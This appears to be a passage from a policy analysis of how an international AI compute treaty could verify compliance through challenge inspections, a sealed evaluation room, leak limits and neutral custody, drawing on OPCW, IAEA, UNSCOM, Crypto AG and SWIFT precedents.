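The alarm does not prove a violation, because honest sites will sometimes set off alarms too. A commenter on the forum version of Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* suggests a category of "potentially training", which would trigger an inspection without counting as proof. That is a sensible standard for a request, but the treaty could also require a second sign from data the verifying state already has, which it can check without opening any records. The number of hashes, for example, indicates roughly how much traffic leaves the site,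 and a cluster sends out much less when it is training than when it is serving users. If power use stays high while the number of hashes falls by 80%, the chips are probably doing something other than their declared work.

The verifying state would normally file the request. A custodian should be able to file one too, because a small country may not dare to accuse a great power.

Approval is harder to settle. Under the test-ban treaty, a majority of the council would have to approve an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The second rule suits compute better because delay helps a cheater, but there is little experience with it. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, and the council's July 2025 agenda still included a report on whether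 the staff were ready to conduct one (OPCW, 2025).

A possible timetable for the invented case is as follows.

| Hours since the pattern began | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 | The monitoring software raises an alarm after a day of readings |
| 30 | The inspected state has given its explanation, and the verifying state files a request |
| 42 | The council's time to block the request runs out |
| 48 | The inspected state enters the records into the evaluation room |
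| 60 | Both governments receive the verdict |

By hour 60, the cluster could have completed 60% of a forbidden run, so the verdict would arrive in time to stop it. A cluster of 30,000 chips would finish the same run in about 33 hours, before the council's deadline. For clusters of that size, the treaty would need shorter deadlines or a rule requiring the operator to pause the suspect work while a request is pending. If the alarm turned out to be false, the pause would have cut off users needlessly.

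The request should name one cluster, one day and one question, in this case whether the declared work accounts for the chips' time. With the log format from the earlier example, that day has 2,400 entries, one for each hour and each group of 100 chips. If hidden training affected at least 10% of them, 30 entries picked at random would have a 96% chance of including an affected one. Rerunning 30 full entries would take 3,000 chip-hours. But Cankaya points out that smaller samples can be just as informative, so the room could rerun one minute from each entry, which would take 50 chip-hours, or about 42 minutes on a rack of 72 chips. A cheater who trained for only part of each hour would be more likely to escape detection, so the verifying state would need to check more minutes.

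The inspected state might refuse to supply the records. Cankaya has argued elsewhere that refusal amounts to a confession when verification carries no significant risks. That condition is hard to meet, because a government may sincerely believe that its rival has compromised the room. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* strikes a reasonable balance by letting a state take whatever measures it thinks necessary to protect its secrets, as long as it still demonstrates compliance. A compute treaty could likewise let a state that distrusts the room offer an immediate inspection of the cluster instead. If the state refused both, the other side could treat that as a violation.

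### Inside the evaluation room

The verifying state sends its challenge, a list of hashes, into the room through a data diode, a link that carries signals in only one direction. In Cankaya's design, only the sending end has a laser, and only the receiving end has a light sensor. The inspected state also watches the fiber for light traveling the wrong way.

The inspected state then supplies the matching plaintext and the part of its manifest that describes the traffic. The state also provides the details needed to repeat the work exactly: the model's weights, the type of chip, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the model processed at once. Fiber splitters send the same input to every computer in the room.

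Cankaya recommends at least three of these computers, one trusted by each government and one by a third party, with different hardware, software and suppliers. Each computer reassembles the packets into files, checks them against the hashes and the manifest, and then reruns the declared work.

A computer simple enough for a government to trust is too slow to run a large AI model. Each party therefore pairs a small, trusted device with a fast processor that it does not fully trust. The small device sends the processor the inputs but withholds the answer that the inspected state claims the model gave, so the processor cannot fake a matching answer.

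In the invented case, the computers would also add up the chip time that the confirmed answers required. If those answers needed only a fifth of the time available, the other four-fifths would be unexplained. The computers compare their verdicts, and a verdict leaves the room only if they all agree. It goes to both governments through a relay like the one that carries the taps' hashes. The output can be as short as the list of hashes checked in the room if the records are in order, and it can identify the hashes of the suspicious data if they are not.

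A check can also end without a verdict. If the plaintext is missing or does not match its hash, the inspected state fails the challenge. If the rerun gives a different answer from the one in the records, the state may have made a false claim or there may have been a technical fault. If the computers disagree with each other, nothing leaves the room. The last two outcomes should lead to an investigation, but Cankaya does not specify its form. A treaty could require inspectors to repeat the check within 12 hours, using the same records and spare machines, and to visit the site if the result is still unclear.

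The room will probably work better for checking inference (serving users) than for checking training. One commenter on the draft accepted that operators can make inference exactly repeatable but doubted that they can do the same for training. If the inspected state explained the power pattern as a small, permitted training job, that explanation might be hard to check in the room.

### How a deliberate fault leaks information

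The verifying state's computer has to read the plaintext, so its makers could program it, for example, to give a wrong verdict whenever the records mention a certain ministry. The computers would then disagree and no verdict would leave the room, but the verifying state's intelligence service would learn one bit of information from its absence, namely that the ministry uses the AI service. From outside, the deliberate error would look the same as one caused by a broken memory chip.

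Cankaya therefore wants the two governments to agree on a fault budget, a rate of faults above which they start to suspect sabotage. The size of the budget matters more than it may seem. If the room reports on each check separately, the verifying state learns which checks failed as well as how many. With *n* checks and at most *f* faults, the number of bits that can leak is

log₂ Σ C(*n*, *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *f*

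For 300 checks and no limit on faults, this comes to 300 bits, enough to reveal a 256-bit encryption key. A limit of three faults reduces it to about 22 bits, which is still much more than three bits. It is safer for the room to finish all 300 checks and release one result at a fixed time. If that result can only be "compliant", "not compliant" or "no agreement", it reveals less than two bits.

A budget of three faults should rarely cause trouble for honest governments. If each check has a 0.1% chance of an accidental fault, only about one in 4,000 audits of 300 checks will have more than three.

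The inspected state could also abuse faults by rigging its own computer to give a different result, which would stop a guilty verdict from leaving the room. Another commenter worried that the inspected state would control both the fault budget and the choice of samples, making such abuse easier. The treaty should set both. The third party's computer can help show which machine's results keep differing, and if it is always the inspected state's, the treaty should count the challenge as failed.

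### How narrow requests add up

Even if every request is narrow and every verdict is honest, a rival can learn a lot by asking often. Suppose it wants to know how many of the cluster's 10,000 chips are being used for the armed forces. It asks whether the number is above 5,000, then above 2,500 or 7,500 depending on the answer, and so on. Fourteen yes-or-no answers give the exact number. A rival that asked every week whether a cluster had been used for training could also work out when a company was likely to release its next model.

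Limiting the number of questions is the simplest defense. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a prototype in which an AI model inspects private files inside a protected processor and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so a quota of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits per session. Rowstron notes that this is too little to reveal a 256-bit key, but four sessions would be enough. The quota should therefore cover a year instead of a session. The prototype also requires trust in the processor's manufacturer, which rival governments would be unlikely to accept.

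A quota also treats all bits alike, although one bit about a customer can matter more than 80 bits of a model's weights. The treaty therefore has to combine quotas with limits on what a government may ask.

| Limit | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | Long series of questions | Allies can pool their quotas |
| Random selection | Choosing records for their intelligence value | A random check may miss the suspicious event |
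| Purpose rule | Questions unrelated to the treaty | A spy can invent a suitable purpose |
| Shared access log | Secret or excessive requests | The log shows what each government suspects |

It is hard to prevent governments from pooling their requests. If five friendly governments can each make ten requests a year, together they have fifty. The treaty could set a quota for each inspected site instead, but then an ally of the inspected state could use it up with harmless requests. It would be better to count requests by bloc and to give back any request that uncovers a violation, so that a government with good evidence does not run out of requests.

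Random selection works well once the request has fixed the cluster and the day. The verifying state needs to choose the time window, because its suspicion concerns that period, but it does not need to choose the entries within it. Both governments can contribute random numbers to the draw, as they do for the packet fields, so neither can steer it toward a particular customer or away from incriminating records.

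Under the chemical weapons annex, inspectors may ask only for information they need for their task and may not record anything unrelated to compliance. In an evaluation room, the two governments could enforce a similar rule by approving a fixed list of questions in advance. The list would include whether a cluster exceeded the training limit, but not whether a particular customer uses the service. Adding a question would require both governments' approval, which would make the system slower to adapt to new ways of cheating.

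The access log should record who made each request, which site and dates it covered, who approved it and what kind of result it produced. Rowstron's prototype uses hashes to link each exchange to the one before it, so nobody can delete an entry without detection. Members not involved in a case could receive a cryptographic commitment to the entry at once and its contents a year later, to protect the requesting state's sources.

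Quotas and a fixed list of questions look like the strongest pair, because the computers in the room can enforce them, whereas a log only helps discover abuse afterwards.

### Disputes over leaks: the OPCW's rules

The OPCW has the most developed procedure for a state that believes an international body has leaked its secrets. Under the annex, the Director-General must promptly investigate when a member alleges a breach or there are enough signs of one. The Director-General can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a court can try them. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. A state also gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to read confidential information about its activities.

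However, the annex states that the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a chemical company that loses a formula this way has no claim against it.

If a breach involves both a member state and the organization, the case goes to the Confidentiality Commission. It has 20 members, four from each of five regions, who serve in a personal capacity. The OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013) set out how a case proceeds. The complaining state describes the breach, estimates the damage and says what remedy it wants. The other side has 30 days to reply, and the commission's chair must offer mediation within another 21 days. Once both sides accept a mediation plan, the mediator has 15 days to bring them together.

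It could therefore take more than two months to hold the first meeting. If mediation fails, the commission can hold a hearing, and the two sides can agree to conciliation or arbitration by a panel of five. After a hearing or conciliation, the commission reports whether a breach occurred, who was responsible and how much damage resulted. It can only recommend a remedy, but it can order steps to protect evidence during the case.

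Nobody knows how well this would work in a real dispute. The OPCW (2016) reported that no state had called on the commission since its creation in 1997. Melono (2024) said in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* that its members were still practicing with a mock case in 2024. The lack of cases may mean that the OPCW guards its files well, that states do not notice leaks, or that they see little point in a long procedure that ends in a recommendation.

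Leaks of compute records would be harder to prove. Each side in an OPCW hearing has to prove the facts it relies on, and a stolen training method leaves little trace when a competitor uses it. A company may suspect theft when a rival's model suddenly improves, but the rival could have discovered the same method independently. The access log would at least show who handled the relevant file and when.

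A compute treaty should keep the OPCW's investigations and neutral panel. It should add a right for the inspected state to suspend further access to the affected type of record for a few days after a credible report of a leak, while the custodian checks its systems. A state under suspicion would be tempted to report a leak to gain time, so any request already filed should go ahead in a different room. The treaty should also add a fund, paid for by members, that compensates companies for proven leaks.

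### Retention and emergencies

The inspected state could keep the plaintext of its workload logs for 90 days and then delete whatever nobody has challenged. A request would block deletion of the records it names until the case closes. Both governments would keep the hashes indefinitely. However, a 90-day limit rules out the later re-examination that Cankaya wants.

Emergency access would apply when the usual timetable is too slow, for example when a large site's hashes stop arriving. The custodian could then open that site's recent power readings and camera footage without waiting for the council. These records can show whether the chips are still running and whether anyone has moved them. Workload logs should still go through the evaluation room, because an emergency would also be a good pretext for stealing them. The council would review the decision within a week, and a government that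 had raised a false emergency would lose part of its quota for the year.

### Withdrawal, collapse and the problem of copies

A state that expects a guilty verdict may prefer to leave the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal. In that time, the cluster in the invented case could carry out 21 forbidden training runs, so monitoring would have to continue throughout. Records from before the state's departure should also stay open to requests for some months afterwards.

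The departing state will want its encrypted deposits back. Returning them achieves little, because the custodian can keep copies. Destroying key shares is more useful. If decryption requires three of five shares and three holders destroy theirs, nobody can decrypt any copy with the remaining two. But a holder who destroys a share in front of witnesses may have copied it earlier, and no test can rule that out.

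It is easier to show that a particular machine no longer holds the data. Cankaya describes filling the machine's memory completely with random data, then having an examiner ask for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine returns them correctly and quickly, it has no room left for anything else. Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of AI servers this way would take tens of minutes, and wiping their drives would take hours. Flash drives contain some spare capacity that users cannot normally reach, and researchers do not yet know how much data a cheater could hide there. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the engineering firm Amodo lists memory wipes among the tools it is still developing.

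The method suits an evaluation room because guards have watched every device and cable, and no copy should exist outside the room. The two governments could also crush the drives once the work is done. A deposit that has spent five years in a foreign archive has not been watched this closely, and someone may have copied it. Records that would remain dangerous after a collapse, such as model weights, should therefore never leave the inspected state.

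### The sealed Iraq archives

When the Security Council closed down UNMOVIC in 2007, the UN had to decide what to do with records that were too dangerous to publish but too valuable to destroy. The commission had searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Its files included information that could help someone build such weapons, and material that governments had supplied in confidence.

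The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 21 November 2007 from the President of the Security Council* called for sealing confidential Iraq files for 30 years and strictly confidential ones for 60. Most UN records open after 20 years, according to the UN Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions*. Once the seal on the Iraq files expires, the Secretary-General reviews them every five years and consults any government that supplied information in confidence. The Secretary-General can then recommend releasing a file, but any Council member can block the release by objecting.

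Governments and bodies such as the IAEA can ask to see files earlier. The letter proposed that a committee of three people consider each request, and the Council could again object. This is a useful model for a compute archive after a treaty ends, but it gives the inspected state no special role. Iraq has no separate right to be consulted about files that describe its sites, unless it supplied the information in confidence. The United States and China would presumably insist on such a right for themselves.

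Separating the dangerous material from the rest was difficult because most of the documents were "sprinkled in some way" with sensitive information, a spokesman told Arms Control Today. According to the UN Security Council's record of its June 2007 meeting, UNMOVIC removed technical details that could help a weapon maker, and the names of foreign companies, banks, countries and individuals, before publishing a long history of Iraq's weapons programs. A compute custodian could avoid much of this work by storing customers' names, site coordinates and technical data in separate files from the start.

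Sealing the archive also did not affect copies already held elsewhere. An Iraqi official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Few to See Full Iraqi Report* that Iraq's declaration of December 2002 had to cover even canneries, breweries and hospitals, as well as any facility drawing more than 10 megawatts. The five permanent members of the Security Council received complete copies that month, and the seal on the UN's files did not oblige them to return them.

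The UN could at least take over UNMOVIC's files in an orderly way because it outlived the commission. Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10* put the money left for closing UNMOVIC at $12 million, and 14 employees stayed on to organize the archive. The UN Secretariat (2009) later issued rules for the records, and the UN still lists those rules as active. If a treaty between the United States and China collapsed, its custodian might have no parent organization and no income. So while the two governments are still on good terms, their treaty should name a successor to hold the sealed records and set aside money for guarding them.

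## Whether a neutral custodian reduces the fear of espionage

The main argument for a neutral custodian is that a government will give an international body records that it would never give its rival. The argument holds only if the custodian can keep those records from the rival's intelligence service. Intelligence services have obtained data from neutral bodies and companies through borrowed staff, break-ins, rigged machines and court orders. They can also learn a good deal from routine reports.

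### UNSCOM: staff and equipment from a member state

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN set up a Special Commission (UNSCOM), the predecessor of UNMOVIC, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Governments lent UNSCOM experts and kept paying them, and the United States supplied many of the experts and much of the equipment.

In January 1999, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq. UNSCOM's leaders had approved some listening to learn how Iraqi guards moved weapons before inspectors arrived. In 1998 the United States took over that operation and decided how much of the intelligence UNSCOM would see.

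That March, The Washington Post described a second operation, which UNSCOM's leaders reportedly knew nothing about. UNSCOM had put cameras at Iraqi sites, and relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio. American technicians hid antennas in the relay stations and intercepted the Iraqi military's communications, most of which were unrelated to banned weapons.

American officials had said in January that they were only helping UNSCOM do its job, which may describe how the approved listening began but not the hidden antennas. American and British forces had bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, and Iraq never let UNSCOM back in. The targets included security units that inspectors had studied, though this does not prove that inspection data helped choose the targets.

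Encrypting UNSCOM's files would not have prevented this spying, because the antennas picked up Iraqi communications directly. Iraq needed the right to take the relay stations apart, but it had just lost a war and was in no position to demand that. A compute treaty could give the inspected state that right without letting it tamper with the instruments. The custodian could deliver ten identical power meters, and the inspected state could pick one at random to install under joint guard and dismantle the other nine. If all ten contained a hidden antenna, careful examiners would need to open only one meter to find it. If only one did, there would be a 90% chance that it was among the nine dismantled.

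UNMOVIC hired its inspectors on UN contracts, and its head, Hans Blix, wanted governments to give it intelligence without getting any back. Those rules made its staff less dependent on their home governments, but they would not have exposed a rigged relay station.

### Break-ins at the OPCW and the IAEA

On April 13, 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in a hotel car park next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. Their rental car contained equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks, with an antenna hidden under a coat. The OPCW was then investigating the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England and a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The Netherlands expelled the men, then made the case public that October. Russia said they had been on a routine trip.

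Russia is a member of the OPCW and was due to receive its findings anyway. It presumably wanted information the OPCW does not share with its members, such as what the staff suspected before they finished their work. Sharing results equally among members therefore does not remove the motive to break in.

The OPCW could have protected its most sensitive files from this attack by keeping them on an isolated network, as the IAEA does. The Dutch security services stopped the operation. A custodian of American and Chinese records would also depend on its host country's security services, and a small neutral country might be unable to catch both countries' spies, or unwilling to anger their governments.

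Iran apparently got further with the IAEA. The IAEA (2025) told its Board in May that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had actively collected and analyzed highly confidential agency documents. These included questions that inspectors planned to ask on upcoming visits, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said the episode went back several years (Shafaq News, *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust*, 2025). He told journalists the agency had established "with all clarity" that its documents were in Iranian hands, according to JNS.

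In a reply that the agency published as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), Iran called this slander and demanded that the agency withdraw it. The agency has not published its evidence or explained how Iran got the documents, so outsiders cannot tell which safeguard failed. An isolated network should stop a hacker but not a bribed employee. Neither an isolated network nor honest staff would have helped if someone had copied the contents of an inspector's laptop in a Tehran hotel room.

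In this case the inspected state was the one spying. A state that knows the inspectors' questions in advance can prepare its answers, so a custodian has to protect its plans from the inspected state as carefully as it protects that state's files from the rival. Choosing workload entries at random removes part of the danger, because there is no list to steal beforehand.

### Crypto AG: a neutral supplier with secret owners

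Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments from the second half of the twentieth century into the twenty-first. Its customers valued its Swiss base because they did not want to buy code machines from a great power. From 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly owned the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein. They had it sell many customers machines with deliberately weak encryption so that American and German analysts could read their messages. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the full story in February 2020.

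Iran was one of the customers. In 1992 it arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, on suspicion of spying and held him for nine months, although he apparently knew nothing about the owners. The Soviet Union and China were cautious and never bought the machines, which protected them better than any assurance from the company could have.

A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the country's intelligence service had known about the operation since 1993 and benefited from it. A custodian in a neutral country should therefore not assume that local suppliers are neutral, or that the host government would warn it about a compromised supplier.

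Published algorithms would have closed most of this route. If a treaty names a public encryption standard, each government can write its own version of the program, give it the same file and key as the custodian's machine, and compare the results. Any difference indicates a fault or deliberate tampering. But the comparison would not detect a machine that encrypts correctly but uses keys its maker can guess. To prevent that, both governments should supply some of the random numbers the machine uses to make its keys.

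### SWIFT: a backup within reach of American subpoenas

SWIFT, a cooperative of banks headquartered in Belgium, carries the messages that banks use to order payments from one another. It kept copies in both Europe and the United States so that a disaster at one center would not destroy them all. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury began to subpoena messages from the American center to investigate terrorist financing. The New York Times made the program public in June 2006.

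SWIFT did not cooperate willingly, and it won some limits on the program. The Treasury could search the messages only for terrorism inquiries, and SWIFT's representatives could watch the searches and stop an improper one. Belgium's privacy commission still concluded in 2006 that SWIFT had broken data protection law.

SWIFT then built a center in Switzerland, and from 2010 its American center no longer stored messages between European banks, so a subpoena to that center could no longer reach them. The United States and the European Union negotiated an agreement instead. Since August 2010 the Treasury has sent its requests for European data through Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks them. The Treasury still receives European messages, but European authorities now have some influence over its access.

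Moving the backup gave European governments bargaining power, but the messages remained readable. A compute custodian would be in a stronger position than SWIFT in any country that had granted it legal immunity. If the custodian held encrypted copies and no key, a court that seized its disks could not read them. The court might also compel a key holder under its authority to hand over a key share, which is a good reason to spread the shares among countries with separate legal systems.

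### Confidential reports that reach the press

A rival may not need spies if the custodian's reports leak. On June 4, 2026, the IAEA circulated a confidential report on Iran to its member states. The Associated Press saw it the same day, and ABC News ran the AP's story as *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). The IAEA's Board did not release the report until June 10.

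Iran's next complaint came that November, after journalists had again seen a new report on the day the agency circulated it. *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Iranian Foreign Ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei blamed American and European pressure for repeated leaks and called them an intentional flaw in the agency's management. The leaks are real, but nobody has shown who is responsible, and the source could be outside the agency, among the 35 governments on the Board.

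The agency could remove the advantage of leaking by publishing each report on the day it sends it out, but the reports would still contain the same information. The June report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), estimates Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kilograms. It also describes regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored such uranium. The agency saw the vehicles on commercial satellite images, which Israeli and American analysts could also buy. The statement that Iran had stored the uranium in the tunnels was more useful to a military planner, and the Board released it officially.

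Even if a compute custodian published much less than this, governments would still learn that a particular state had something unexplained.

Even an accurate and fully public finding can endanger the inspected state, and no custodian can prevent this by guarding its files better. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Israel attacked the next day. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, cites reports that Israel timed its strikes to follow the finding and used it as a justification for war. Alvira points out that such a finding does not prove that a state has a secret weapons program, although other governments may treat it as proof.

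### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran accused the IAEA of helping its enemies long before the war of June 2025. In September 2012, Iran's nuclear chief, Fereydoun Abbasi, told the agency's annual conference that saboteurs had blown up power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant on August 17, and that inspectors had asked for a surprise visit the next morning. He suggested that terrorists and saboteurs had infiltrated the agency. Abbasi gave no proof that any inspector had known about the explosion, though the timing may have looked suspicious.

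The best-documented incident also involves Fordow. On May 14, 2025, two IAEA inspectors took some pages of the plant's design description to Vienna instead of returning them to the agency's office at the site. The agency noticed the mistake, gave the pages back on May 26 and expressed regret, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It said the pages described part of the interior but contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. In August, Iran called the inspectors' actions a breach of the safeguards agreement and withdrew its approval of both. The agency replied that there had been no breach of confidentiality and that withdrawing approval was unjustified.

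The United States bombed Fordow on June 22, less than four weeks after the pages were returned, but no public evidence connects the pages to the attack. American planners had other sources. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said four days after the bombing that specialists at a defense agency had been studying the plant since 2009. Still, the incident shows how easily a rule against removing documents can fail. Two experienced inspectors broke it, apparently by accident, and Iran could not have known whether anyone had copied the pages in the 12 days before they came back. An evaluation room that nobody can leave without being searched would have stopped the pages from getting out.

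Iran more broadly accuses the IAEA of passing information to Israel and the United States. Iranian state media claimed in June 2025 that secret documents showed the agency giving Israel the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed. An online encyclopedia article, *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents*, attributes their release to years of work by Iran's intelligence ministry. If that is right, it supports the IAEA's finding that Iran had been collecting the agency's files, but it does not establish that the agency gave anyone names.

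The accusations continued in 2026. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) quotes Mohammad Eslami, Iran's current nuclear chief, as saying that Grossi had "become one of our enemies" and was relaying information to the others. The agency did not immediately respond. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also wrote to the agency that month about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program, and stressed the need to keep agency information from misuse. The concern is reasonable, since $20 million is 200 years' pay for an employee who earns $100,000 a year.

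Iran also objects to intelligence passing the other way, from governments to the agency. In its reply of June 2025, Iran argued that the agency's assessment of four Iranian sites rested on forged documents from Israel, which it described as an enemy that attacks Iran and assassinates its scientists. The agency's report on those sites lists third parties among its sources, along with soil samples, satellite images and its own inspections. Stricter secrecy would not settle this dispute, because it is about whether the agency judges evidence fairly.

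Nobody has published evidence that the IAEA gave Israel or the United States confidential information about Iran. But the agency cannot easily prove that it didn't, because outsiders cannot check what its staff have read or said. Israel could raise a similar suspicion. In June 2025 Iran claimed to have seized a large set of Israeli nuclear files. Grossi said they seemed to concern the Soreq research center, which the agency inspects, according to The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*. Iran said it had infiltrated its sources but gave no details, and there is no evidence that the agency was the source.

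Meanwhile, the agency lost nearly all its access to Iran's nuclear sites.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 13–24, 2025 | Israel and then the United States bomb nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdraws its inspectors by the end of the month |
| July 2, 2025 | Iran enacts a law suspending cooperation |
| September 9, 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on how to resume inspections |
| November 20, 2025 | The Board demands access and data on enriched uranium, and Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
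| February 2, 2026 | Iran tells the IAEA that normal safeguards are "legally untenable" |
| February 28, 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again, and the IAEA stops its verification work |
| June and September 2026 | Inspectors visit the Bushehr power plant, but no other site |

In November 2025, the IAEA Board passed a resolution on Iran by 19 votes to 3, with 12 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). A year later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that Iran was "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). By then the agency had not checked Iran's most highly enriched uranium for 17 months, although its guidelines call for monthly checks.

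### Separating the fear of leaks from the threat of attack

According to The Jerusalem Post, Iran has justified refusing access by saying that the agency would pass classified information to the countries that attacked Iran. In its formal letters, Iran gives a different reason. In the letter of February 2026, it cited aggression and continuing threats. In November, Iran told the agency that inspections could not resume while the American president was threatening to strike its nuclear facilities again. At the Board meeting that month, Iran's ambassador said that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

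If the threat of attack is the main obstacle, a better custodian would not restore access, because the attackers already know where Natanz and Fordow are. Iran would need a ceasefire it could trust, which a custodian cannot provide.

Still, the threat of attack makes a leak much more harmful. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, and the agency still does not know exactly where it is. Once Iran provides the coordinates, they will be in the agency's files, where a spy could find them. Iran could reasonably fear such a leak even if it trusted every inspector it had met.

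Iran's conduct before the second round of attacks suggests that it did not treat every inspector as a spy. By late February 2026, it had let the agency into every undamaged facility at least once except a power plant under construction, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. It kept inspectors away from the bombed sites and the enriched uranium. Israel and the United States could have used an inspection report on those to learn whether their bombs had worked and what was left to hit. But Iran may also have kept inspectors out to hide uranium or to use access as leverage in negotiations.

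Some evidence suggests that Iran's fear of espionage is a pretext. Iran began to restrict monitoring in February 2021, more than four years before the war. According to RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, the July 2025 law made cooperation conditional on both the safety of Iranian sites and scientists and recognition of a right to enrich uranium. Recognizing that right would not make the agency's files any safer. Iran ended the Cairo agreement because of a Board vote, not a new leak. Alvira argues that Iran has used the attacks as a smokescreen to avoid old questions about its program.

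Grossi has rejected the argument that war makes inspections too dangerous, pointing out that inspectors have worked in Ukraine throughout the war there. That is a good answer to concerns about the inspectors' safety, but a weaker one to Iran's fear of becoming a target, because Ukraine wants inspectors at its plants and does not expect their findings to help Russia bomb the plants.

Iran's fear of leaks was probably genuine but unlikely to be decisive. Iran had long admitted inspectors despite that fear, and they lost nearly all access after the bombing. The case is therefore weaker evidence about neutral custody than Iran's accusations suggest. It does show that an inspected state can use an unprovable charge of spying to justify a refusal it may have other reasons for.

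### Governments that accept monitoring

Iran provides some of the best evidence that governments will tolerate a custodian they distrust. The IAEA carried out 493 inspections there in 2024, more than one a day, according to figures Iran quoted in its official reply. Iran had also approved 125 inspectors who were working in the agency's Iran office. It was already accusing the agency of bias, but it still let inspectors in because refusing would have done it more harm.

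Many other states allow the IAEA to transmit camera images and sensor readings from their nuclear plants, as the agency's record during the pandemic shows. Most of this data would be of little use to an enemy. For example, images of a spent fuel pool show that the fuel is still there, which the operator wants everyone to believe.

Uranium enrichment plants are a harder test because their centrifuges are commercial secrets and could also help a country build a bomb. In the early 1980s, six countries, including Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, agreed with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, on how to inspect these plants. Inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but the rules limit how often they can enter and what they may see, so operators do not have to rely only on the inspectors' discretion to protect their secrets. AI developers would probably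 want similar limits, with the evaluation room restricting what anyone can see.

Even military rivals host monitoring stations for the CTBTO. The United States and Russia each have more than 30 of its facilities, and China has about a dozen. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023 but remained part of the network. These governments know that their rivals receive the readings, so they cannot be relying on the CTBTO to keep the data secret. They accept the stations because ground tremors and filtered air normally reveal little except a nuclear test. When the air over Russia held evidence of a failed weapon test in 2019, several Russian stations stopped transmitting.

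States have therefore accepted monitoring when the data were harmless, when strict rules limited what inspectors saw, or when refusing would have seriously harmed their interests. None of these cases involved a great power giving a neutral body readable records as sensitive as model weights.

### Good motives and unreadable files

One clear advantage of neutral custody over direct exchange is that the rival no longer receives the records automatically. It has to steal them, and may fail, as Russia did in The Hague. Each attempt also risks exposure.

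The comparison with national custody is much less favorable, because the custodian's copy is one more target. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance per year of stealing a record from the inspected state's own archive and a 5% chance of stealing a readable copy from the custodian, and that the two chances are independent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (0.98 × 0.95)¹⁰ ≈ 51%

Without the custodian's copy, the total risk of theft would be 18%. If the copy is encrypted and the thief also needs three of five key shares, the total stays at about 18%, because the earlier estimate for that theft is only 0.12%. The true probabilities are unknown, and a flaw in software that everyone uses would raise them. The encryption, rather than the custodian's neutrality, keeps the added risk small.

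A government can trust a custodian because it believes the staff have good motives, or because it has checked that they cannot read its records. The cases support the second reason more strongly.

| Case | Did the organization's leaders mean to protect the data? | Would unreadable files have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM's relay stations | Apparently yes | No, because the antennas picked up Iraqi communications directly |
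| The OPCW in 2018 | Yes | Yes, for any files that staff did not need to read |
| The IAEA's documents | Yes | Only partly, because inspectors must be able to read their own plans |
| Crypto AG | No | Yes, but customers had bought the machines to get exactly that |
| SWIFT | Yes, but it had to obey subpoenas | Yes, if the keys were out of reach |
| Leaked IAEA reports | As far as anyone has shown | No, because governments have to read the conclusions |

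Good motives were not enough in most of these cases. Only Crypto AG's owners set out to betray the people who relied on it, and the company looked as neutral as the others.

Making the files unreadable also helps reduce fear because the inspected state can test the encryption, but not the private intentions of an official in Vienna. If the IAEA had stored Iran's plant designs so that opening them required several key holders and left a permanent log entry, it could have answered Iran's accusations with the log. A hostile government might still say that the log was false, but that claim would be easier to examine.

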